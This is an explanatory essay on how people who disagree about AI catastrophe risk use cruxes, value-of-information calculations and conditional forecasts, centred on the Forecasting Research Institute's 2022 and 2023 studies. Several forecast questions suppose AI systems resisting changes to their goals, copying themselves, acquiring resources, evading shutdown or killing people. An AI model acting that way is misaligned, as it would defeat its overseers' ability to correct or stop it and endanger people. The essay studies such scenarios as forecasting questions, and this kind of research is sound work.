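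This procedure can improve a theory without showing whether it is true. The participants also decide for themselves whether an argument is new enough to count, and both would like to publish. Kahneman recalls the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that improve when challenged and theories that survive only through defensive changes. As a rough check on an AI scenario, if the concerned reader answers each objection to step 4 by adding an assumption, she should lower her probability estimate unless she has good evidence for those assumptions.

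Conditional forecasts can bring some evidence back into the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute used forecasts in place of an experiment in its 2023 study of AI risk. Suppose the skeptic, who put the whole sequence at 1.0% after his pre-mortem, thinks there is a 10% chance that by 2030 a system in ordinary use will try to stop its developers from changing its goals. He says that he would then raise his estimate to 5.5%. To be consistent, he must also lower it to 0.5% if this doesn't happen, since

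0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.0%.

The skeptic can't promise to become more worried in one case and leave his estimate unchanged in the other. The two readers can choose such events by their value of information (how much the answer is expected to change one person's belief) or their value of discrimination (how much it is expected to change the gap between their beliefs). In 2030, the skeptic may argue that the event didn't count, so he and the concerned reader should define it precisely in advance and name someone else to decide whether it has happened.

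They could also agree on an indicator and measure it repeatedly. For step 2, this might be the time a company's researchers need to achieve a fixed improvement in a model, measured every year by someone with access to the company's records. A trend over several years is harder to dismiss as a fluke than a single event. The readers would have to say beforehand how much faster research must become to count as a sharp acceleration, and what they would conclude if the acceleration stopped after two years. They would still learn little about step 5 from this indicator.

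If two readers of a scenario can't agree on any test, they can write a joint statement. Kahneman once did this with two former friends who had written a hostile comment on one of his papers. They first listed what they agreed on and then set out their conflicting views topic by topic, which he thought served everyone far better than the sarcastic reply he had already drafted. A joint statement can't prove anyone wrong, but if the two readers find they both expect automated research and disagree only about what training does to a system's goals, they will know which experiments to discuss next.

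## Cruxes: measuring which future events would change a belief about AI risk

People who disagree about AI risk can easily name events that might change their minds. The participants and organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought of about 250. Most would have changed beliefs very little, so two readers of a scenario need a way to find the few worth defining precisely and watching for.

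A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's belief about the matter in dispute. The concerned reader found one when she steelmanned the objection to step 2 (the sharp acceleration). If small training runs turn out to predict large ones poorly, she will lower her estimate.

### Double crux

Her question may not be a crux for the skeptic, who might doubt step 2 because customers are slow to try new models. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method called double crux for finding a question whose answer would change both people's minds. They state their disagreement precisely, and each lists the beliefs their own conclusion depends on. They then look for a belief that appears on both lists and discuss that instead.

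For the two readers, the crux might be whether a company can keep improving its models for a year without any customer feedback. The skeptic will raise his estimate for step 2 if it can, and the concerned reader will lower hers if it can't.

*Double Crux* gives the example of two people arguing about space exploration. One wants to spend more on it, the other calls that a decadent waste, and the conversation stops because each is defending a position. They would learn more by asking what each expects the money to achieve.

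CFAR's instructions were provisional, and the method may help partly by giving people a goal other than winning. It works best for beliefs that the answer to a single question could overturn. An answer usually shifts a forecast only partway, so forecasters need to measure how large the shift would be.

### Cruxes and red flags

An event that would change someone's mind a great deal can still be a poor crux if it is unlikely to happen. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their report on the 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes that matter in expectation, weighting the size of each change of mind by how likely it is. They call an event a "red flag" if it would make someone much more worried, however unlikely it is, and a "green flag" if it would make them much less worried.

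For example, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%. That would rise to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median skeptic put the chance of this at only about 0.2%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

A government deciding what to monitor may care more about red flags than cruxes, because it must prepare for unlikely disasters. Two people who want to make progress on their disagreement by 2030 should prefer cruxes, because with a red flag they will probably find out only that something they both thought unlikely did not happen.

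### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the value of information (VOI), the expected change in one person's belief, with a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and if they do, she will raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast if they don't follows from these numbers:

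(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%.

The calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose she moves from an old forecast *q* to a new forecast *p*. If *p* is right, the move improves her score on average by

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log₁₀(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

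VOI = P(crux) × D(forecast if it happens, forecast now) + P(no crux) × D(forecast if it doesn't, forecast now).

This formula reproduces the published figures for the example:

1. If the crux happens, D = 0.28 × log₁₀(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log₁₀(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797.
2. If it doesn't, D = 0.1569 × log₁₀(0.1569/0.20) + 0.8431 × log₁₀(0.8431/0.80) = 0.00267.
3. The average is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

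The number 0.0045 means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most informative question possible, which is whether the catastrophe happens. An oracle who answered that would send her forecast to 100% or 0%. The expected gain would be

0.20 × log₁₀(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log₁₀(1/0.80) = 0.2173.

Her crux is therefore worth 0.0045/0.2173, or 2.08% of the maximum, which is similar to the value of the concerned group's best questions.

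The same calculation can be used to tell a crux from a red flag. The skeptic in the five-step example gives the whole sequence a 1.0% probability. The first event below is the one he considered in the previous section. All the figures are invented.

| Event by 2030 | His probability | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system in ordinary use tries to stop its developers from changing its goals | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.0028 | 11% |
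| A system deliberately kills more than a thousand people | 0.1% | 30% | 0.97% | 0.0003 | 1.4% |

The killings would alarm him far more, but the other event is worth about eight times as much to him as a question.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because many participants gave very low probabilities. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If they had squared the differences, as the Brier score does, the second change would have counted 900 times as much as the first. With the formula above, it still counts about nine times as much, so the logarithm alone doesn't put the two changes in the order they wanted. Dividing by each person's maximum puts them in that order, because the first change is then 4.9% of the maximum and the second is 0.8%.

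### Value of discrimination

A question can be very informative for two people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected change in their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement between two people as the sum of what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, this sum is D(*p*, *q*) + D(*q*, *p*). VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement once the answer to the crux question is known.

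In one example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The crux is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030.

| Probability | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth | 1% | 44% |
| Extinction, if growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction, if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

1. If Bob is right, Alice would gain 0.5103 by adopting his forecast. If Alice is right, Bob would gain 0.1993 by adopting hers. Their disagreement is 0.7096.
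2. If growth happens, they will both say 90% and their disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, it will be 0.0052.
3. To average these, they need one probability of growth. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Alice's odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 and Bob's are 0.44/0.56 = 0.786. The square root of their product is 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%.
4. The expected disagreement is 0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.0052 = 0.0048.
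5. VOD is 0.7096 − 0.0048 = 0.7048, or 99.3% of the maximum, which would be complete agreement.

A question with a positive VOD, like this one, is a convergent crux. The two forecasts can converge even if only one changes much. If growth doesn't happen, Alice's forecast will hardly change and Bob's will drop almost to hers.

A divergent crux has a negative VOD, so people expect to disagree more once they know the answer. Two participants in the study, aliased Riley and Claire, considered whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, which would fall to 15% if this happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%, for a combined probability of about 5%. Riley's forecast will therefore probably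 rise, and the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

Riley wouldn't expect the gap to grow. Weighted by Riley's own 20%, the two possible forecasts average 30%, which is where Riley started. The increase appears only because the calculation uses a combined probability that neither person holds.

A question can be a convergent crux only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Alice and Bob both gave transformative growth a 20% chance. Each person's forecasts with and without that growth, weighted by probability, would have to average to their present forecast, so the gap between Alice and Bob would on average be at least as large as it is now. The same is true on the logarithmic scale. Alice and Bob should therefore look for events that one of them expects and the other doesn't. If they already agree on an event's probability, they may both learn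 a lot from it, but they can't expect it to narrow their disagreement.

### How far a coherent forecaster can expect to move

Skeptics of AI risk often say that hardly anything likely to happen soon would change their forecasts much. Someone with a very low forecast has to expect small changes, so this is not necessarily stubbornness.

As with the skeptic's 5.5% and 0.5%, a coherent forecaster's possible later forecasts must average out to the present one. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks there is a chance *x* that by 2030 their forecast will be above 1%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be more than *x* × 1%. Since the average has to be 0.1%,

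*x* × 1% < 0.1%, so *x* < 10%.

Even if the chance of the skeptic's risk estimate rising to 1% were close to 10%, the estimate would have to fall almost to zero otherwise. A more realistic skeptic might see a 5% chance of their estimate rising to 1% and expect it to fall to about 0.05% otherwise.

One skeptic in the study noticed this limit while forecasting. The skeptic had put the risk at 0.000001%, then guessed at about a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," the skeptic wrote, and multiplied it by ten.

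People with higher forecasts can coherently expect to move by many more percentage points. Someone at 25% can expect a 75% chance of falling to 0.5%, provided that they would otherwise rise to 98.5%. It is therefore fairer to compare the two groups' open-mindedness by share of the maximum VOI than by expected movement in percentage points. The median skeptic's best question had 9.5% of the maximum VOI, against 5.3% for the median concerned participant.

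A closed-minded skeptic could also give a low forecast and expect small updates, so the limit doesn't prove that anyone is open-minded. A better test is whether a skeptic can name an unlikely event that would multiply their forecast by ten, and whether they raise the forecast if that event happens.

### What a conditional forecast leaves unclear

VOI and VOD are only as reliable as the conditional forecasts behind them. The study asked people how likely catastrophe would be if a crux happened. Respondents could consider only what the event would cause, or also what it would reveal about the world. Suppose the US government passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might make AI safer, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. A forecaster could reasonably believe that the laws help and still become more worried on hearing that they had passed.

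Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered what the event would reveal when they answered. For example, one concerned participant took a year of more than 15% economic growth to mean that very powerful AI existed and hadn't yet killed everyone, which was reassuring. This is the right way to answer if the aim is to find out what would change someone's mind. But an official who wants to know whether a law would reduce the risk needs a forecast in which only the law changes.

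Two people may also interpret the same question as describing different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned forecaster might picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture a program that only technically meets the definition. Their forecasts would then differ even if they would react the same way to each event. One skeptic made this point about a question on self-replicating AI, noting that a system might be only barely able to replicate itself.

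A more precise definition helps, but it can leave out what people cared about. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to AI risk. Yet when the question was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030, the median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their belief about AI risk at all, whatever the answer. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Another said everything depended on who decided what counted, and called their own forecast "essentially meaningless".

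The study also did not ask what people would believe if a crux did *not* happen. The researchers calculated this from the other three answers, as with the 15.7% above. This saves time and guarantees consistent numbers, but it can magnify small errors when the crux is likely. Suppose a forecaster's current estimate is 20%, they give a crux an 80% chance, and they would raise their estimate to 24% if it happened. Their implied estimate if it doesn't happen is 4%. If they had said 25% instead of 24%, it would be zero. Few people can tell 24% from 25% when they imagine the world after some event, and they might have given a very different answer if asked directly.

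Some answers implied a probability below zero, and the researchers asked the participants who gave them to revise them. Of 647 sets of forecasts, they dropped six that remained impossible and seven more that implied certainty one way or the other. The low number of exclusions suggests that participants mostly understood the task, though consistent forecasts can still be poor.

The study also did not ask what people would believe if several cruxes happened together, so one cannot simply add up the cruxes' values. Suppose the skeptic would go from 1% to 3% if a system either evaded shutdown or secretly acquired money. If both happened, he might stay at 3% because the second event gave him no new evidence, or go to 20% because a system that can do both is far more dangerous. A set of individually weak cruxes might therefore explain much more of a disagreement than any one of them does, or only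 slightly more.

Finally, people may not know how they would react to an event. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes considering two deadly AI events, their median forecast of catastrophe if the events happened was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which was below their original forecast, so the events now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, but a few lowered their forecasts substantially when policymakers began paying attention to AI risk during the study.

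There is very little evidence on whether anyone makes this kind of conditional forecast accurately. VOI is probably most reliable for separating questions that matter to someone from those that don't, and much less reliable for ranking two questions with similar scores.

### Strength of evidence

Another objection is that a single probability doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die. They have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. They might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides they have seen. But they know of only one star on six sides, so the evidence for a star supports just 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars, so a chance as high as 4/6 is plausible. This wide range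 comes from ignorance about what is on the die rather than from the randomness of the roll.

Lohn argues that ignorance is also the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He shows that a forecast of 25% could come from an expert who assigns these parts 25%, 75% and 0%, or from one who assigns them 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both are a third as certain that the catastrophe will happen as that it won't, but the first claims to know the odds while the second claims to know almost nothing.

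VOI captures part of this difference. The second expert should expect new evidence to move the forecast a lot, while the first should expect to stay near 25% until the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The second expert's cruxes should therefore have much higher VOI, but only if the missing evidence could arrive by 2030. An expert who doesn't know how systems far beyond today's will behave may find no informative question that resolves by then, in which case VOI can't distinguish them from the expert who knows the odds.

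Lohn proposes also asking people how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would be subjective too, and experts might interpret "strong" as differently as they interpret "resist being shut down", but the questions take little time. The skeptic's 35% for step 3, unintended goals, could rest on many experiments in which training worked as intended, or on a lack of experiments in which it failed. In the first case, the concerned reader should ask whether those experiments apply to more capable systems. In the second, both should start by running experiments.

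## The forecasting studies that paired AI-risk skeptics with concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which people who disagree about AI risk tried to persuade each other. In 2022 it held a large tournament about many threats to humanity, and the opposing groups barely changed each other's minds. In 2023 it ran a small adversarial collaboration on AI alone to find out why.

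### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the count as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a post that Williams wrote with the institute reverses the two numbers.

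Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to write for those who disagreed with them.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about other causes of extinction, such as nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI.

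Four months of discussion hardly changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the result puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that only much more capable systems will be dangerous. But the same people also overestimated everyone else's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is harder to explain by such a belief.

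Readers and participants had simpler explanations, several of which Rosenberg and colleagues quote in their report on the 2023 study. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not met the arguments for AI extinction before the study and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Damien Laird noticed that team discussions tailed off. Peter McCluskey, who took part, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also blamed himself for being "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people held that view.

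### Recruiting and running the 2023 collaboration

If these critics were right, well-informed people given more time and better opponents should have converged. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants, who worked together from 1 April to 31 May 2023.

The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and cooperating with others. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people they chose had good public records on short-range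 forecasts.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either annual world output stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below one million. A world where AI systems hold all the power but billions of people live on would not count.

The organisers gave the skeptics more preparation, asking them to read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

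Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls.

The organisers narrowed down the 250 or so proposed cruxes in stages. Every two weeks they turned about eleven into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. They then worded four questions more carefully and asked for about an hour's work on each. For every question, participants also gave a conditional forecast of catastrophe.

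### Who moved, and why

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics: range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned: range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, so the group didn't move consistently in either direction.

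Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and nobody in that group raised one. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and prominent figures were speaking publicly about the danger. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had mostly left out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

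Opponents may have contributed to the second and fourth of these changes, since the study gave people a reason to re-examine their models. But no comparison group spent the same two months forecasting without opponents. Some of the concerned participants would probably have become less worried just by reading the news.

When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the skeptics. These forecasts are closer than the ones for existential catastrophe but still very far apart, so the disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people might survive.

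### Whether the two groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, including that the groups misunderstood each other's arguments. To check this, they asked all participants in a final survey for the three best arguments on each side, then grouped the answers into themes.

| Argument | Did its own side give it? | Did the other side give it? |
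|---|---|---|
| *For lower risk* | | |
| Many things would all have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Yes | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| *For higher risk* | | |
| Making AI pursue the intended goals is hard | Yes | Yes |
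| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes | Yes |
| Developers have incentives to be careless | Yes | Yes |
| AI progress is fast | Yes | Yes |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to new technology | Yes | Yes |
| Survival needs many things to go right | Yes | No |
| A danger this large calls for caution even if it is unlikely | Seldom | Yes |

The lists match well. There are also partial matches that the themes don't show. For example, one concerned participant mentioned that there might be "no point" in an AI killing everybody. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, which seems fair. Alexander's suspicion that people had never heard the arguments can't explain why these skeptics remained skeptical.

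This doesn't count as passing an ideological Turing test, because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of using blind judges. Three short arguments are also easy to repeat after eight weeks of hearing them. The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether it had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants complained in their comments that the other group had misunderstood them.

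Some individual answers might have fooled a judge. One skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, wrote as a concerned expert that "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the skeptics had given no convincing reason to set aside instrumental convergence. But a good judge would look for the mismatches in the table. Several skeptics thought the best argument for concern was that people should prepare for the worst even if it is improbable. That argument appeals to someone who finds the danger improbable, and few people who put the risk at 25% need it. Caplan similarly suspected that fake atheists gave themselves away by dwelling on the problem of evil.

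The missing argument about survival may matter more. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that this argument came first on the concerned group's own list but was absent from the skeptics' version. Skeptics think extinction would require a long chain of events, whereas some concerned participants think survival would. A skeptic could know every other argument on the list and still not see why the concerned group starts from such a high estimate of the risk.

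### Expectations for 2030

For most events, the two groups' forecasts did not come much closer when both assumed the event would happen by 2030. This is evidence against another possible explanation for their disagreement, that they expected different things to happen by then. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement.

The table below gives median answers for some of the questions. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens. The concerned group initially put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.10%.

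| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the intended goals | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
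| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn nothing if AI safety researchers changed their minds. One skeptic, called Gus, saw no reason to follow those researchers because they "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but much less than if safety researchers did.

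Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect expectations about evidence than the tribal loyalty it resembles. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen surprising new evidence. But even with a crux of this kind, the two sides still don't know what evidence would persuade those people.

Beyond this, the concerned group cared most about whether researchers would learn to control what AI systems want. The skeptics cared about lethal technologies and about real cases of AI seeking power, such as a system that developers have to shut down or one that swings an election. The median person in each group would not change their forecast at all in response to popular topics such as growth reaching 4%, AI writing successful apps and academic reviews on its own, or the US government requiring testing before release.

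### The evaluation crux and its criteria

One question did better than the rest at narrowing the gap. It asks whether, by 31 December 2030, ARC Evals (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR) or a project with similar aims will conclude that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

1. devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help;
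2. acquire resources effectively;
3. evade being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

Either the ten-minute or the hour-long version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, who are the median pair on this question.

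| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of 22.2%. On the logarithmic scale used for the value of discrimination, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, which is 5.35% of 22.7. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a slightly smaller effect:

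0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, or 1.0 point less than now.

Nearly all of the progress toward agreement would come if 2030 passes without evaluators finding these abilities, because Yael would become less worried while Blake's view would stay the same. If evaluators do find them, the two would end up further apart in percentage points, because Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

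The concerned participants disagreed about whether they would become more or less worried if evaluators caught a dangerous AI. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it.

Anyone checking this crux against the evidence of 2026 has to apply all of the criteria together. A model that copies itself to another machine during a test, but that an operator can easily switch off, has shown only part of what the question requires. A break-in to a company's computers by AI agents is alarming and may be good evidence about the second or third ability, but it is not the evaluator's conclusion that the question requires. An evaluator that says it can't rule out these abilities hasn't concluded that models have them. It is also debatable whether a developer's own safety team counts as a project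 with similar aims. Results like these can reasonably raise someone's estimate of how likely the crux is to happen, but they don't settle it.

The detailed criteria have problems too. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong was unsure how to interpret them, and thought one requirement would be much harder than the others for frontier models built to run on specialised hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to do the same thing. Whoever judges the question in 2030 may have to decide whether meeting only the easier requirements is enough.

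### Expectations for the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe outcomes: extinction caused by AI, whether deliberate or accidental; the loss of half the population; and average self-rated well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
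| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. This is true, but part of the agreement comes from combining very different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. But the skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group that people would misuse AI and make life much worse by 2100 (4% against 2%).

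A forecast for the year 3023 also has very little evidence behind it. Some earlier research found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on certain questions, though they did much worse than they did over two years. Many participants said their own long-range numbers were rough. The answers are still useful for showing where the two groups' expectations differ.

The skeptics and the concerned experts gave similar odds that powerful AI will arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never".

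Skeptics gave several reasons for the extra four centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might be important and very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control physical resources. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. In the five-step example, skeptics would accept step 1 much more readily than the claim that the later steps follow soon afterwards.

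Participants also considered whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The highest forecast from a skeptic was 11.2%, below the lowest from a concerned participant, which was 15%. It would be easy to conclude that they should argue about growth. But they didn't agree on what such growth would mean, even within their own groups:

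| If growth exceeds 15% in some year | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is higher | 5 | 5 |
| Risk is lower | 6 | 2 |
| No difference | 0 | 4 |

Some thought that an economy growing so fast would contain AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. Two people could therefore come to agree about growth and still disagree about catastrophe as much as before.

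### Differences in worldview

The last explanation was that the groups have different views of how the world works in general. Skeptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

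Readers of the institute's summary argued about that last difference. One asked whether concerned people trust long arguments on every subject or only on AI. If only on AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The institute lists this as a question for future research. Another reader replied that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, while people who expect no break can point to the past.

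A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader argued that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The reader added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake in the danger being real, since it would make them some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

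The point about personal stakes is fair, but it can't show which argument is wrong. The evidence from unmoved forecasters is also weaker than it looks, because the organisers chose these eleven partly for having low forecasts after four months of discussion in 2022, which excluded any superforecasters who had been persuaded.

The two sides disagree about which past cases AI resembles, so the dispute isn't simply between theory and history. The concerned group also draws on history when it cites the extinction of large mammals. Facts can sometimes help with this disagreement. One of the six concerned participants who shifted their views did so after learning more about those extinctions.

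Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered if the skeptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave participants a personality test, and the difference in hours could equally reflect how busy the AI researchers were.

### Selection, funding and size

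Critics of the 2022 tournament had complained about its experts, so it made sense to ask Open Philanthropy for people who could present the case for concern well. But Open Philanthropy funded the study and was also a major funder of work on AI risk. It helped choose the concerned experts, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied some of the specialists who answered the skeptics' questions. If this biased the study, it should have raised the skeptics' forecasts, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, and the larger movement was downward. The funding is therefore a poor explanation for the main result, though it may have affected which arguments people discussed.

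The selection of participants limits the results more seriously. The organisers chose people with very high or very low forecasts and left out those in between, who might have changed their forecasts more. The two groups don't represent AI researchers or forecasters in general, and with eleven people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed a median noticeably. Different recruits would also alter most of the crux rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few questions, including the concerned group's top ones, stayed near the top when they accounted for chance.

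Many skeptics also disliked being called skeptics. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Reporting only the medians of 0.12% and 20% can make the two groups look further apart on policy than they were.

### How accurate the 2022 forecasts were

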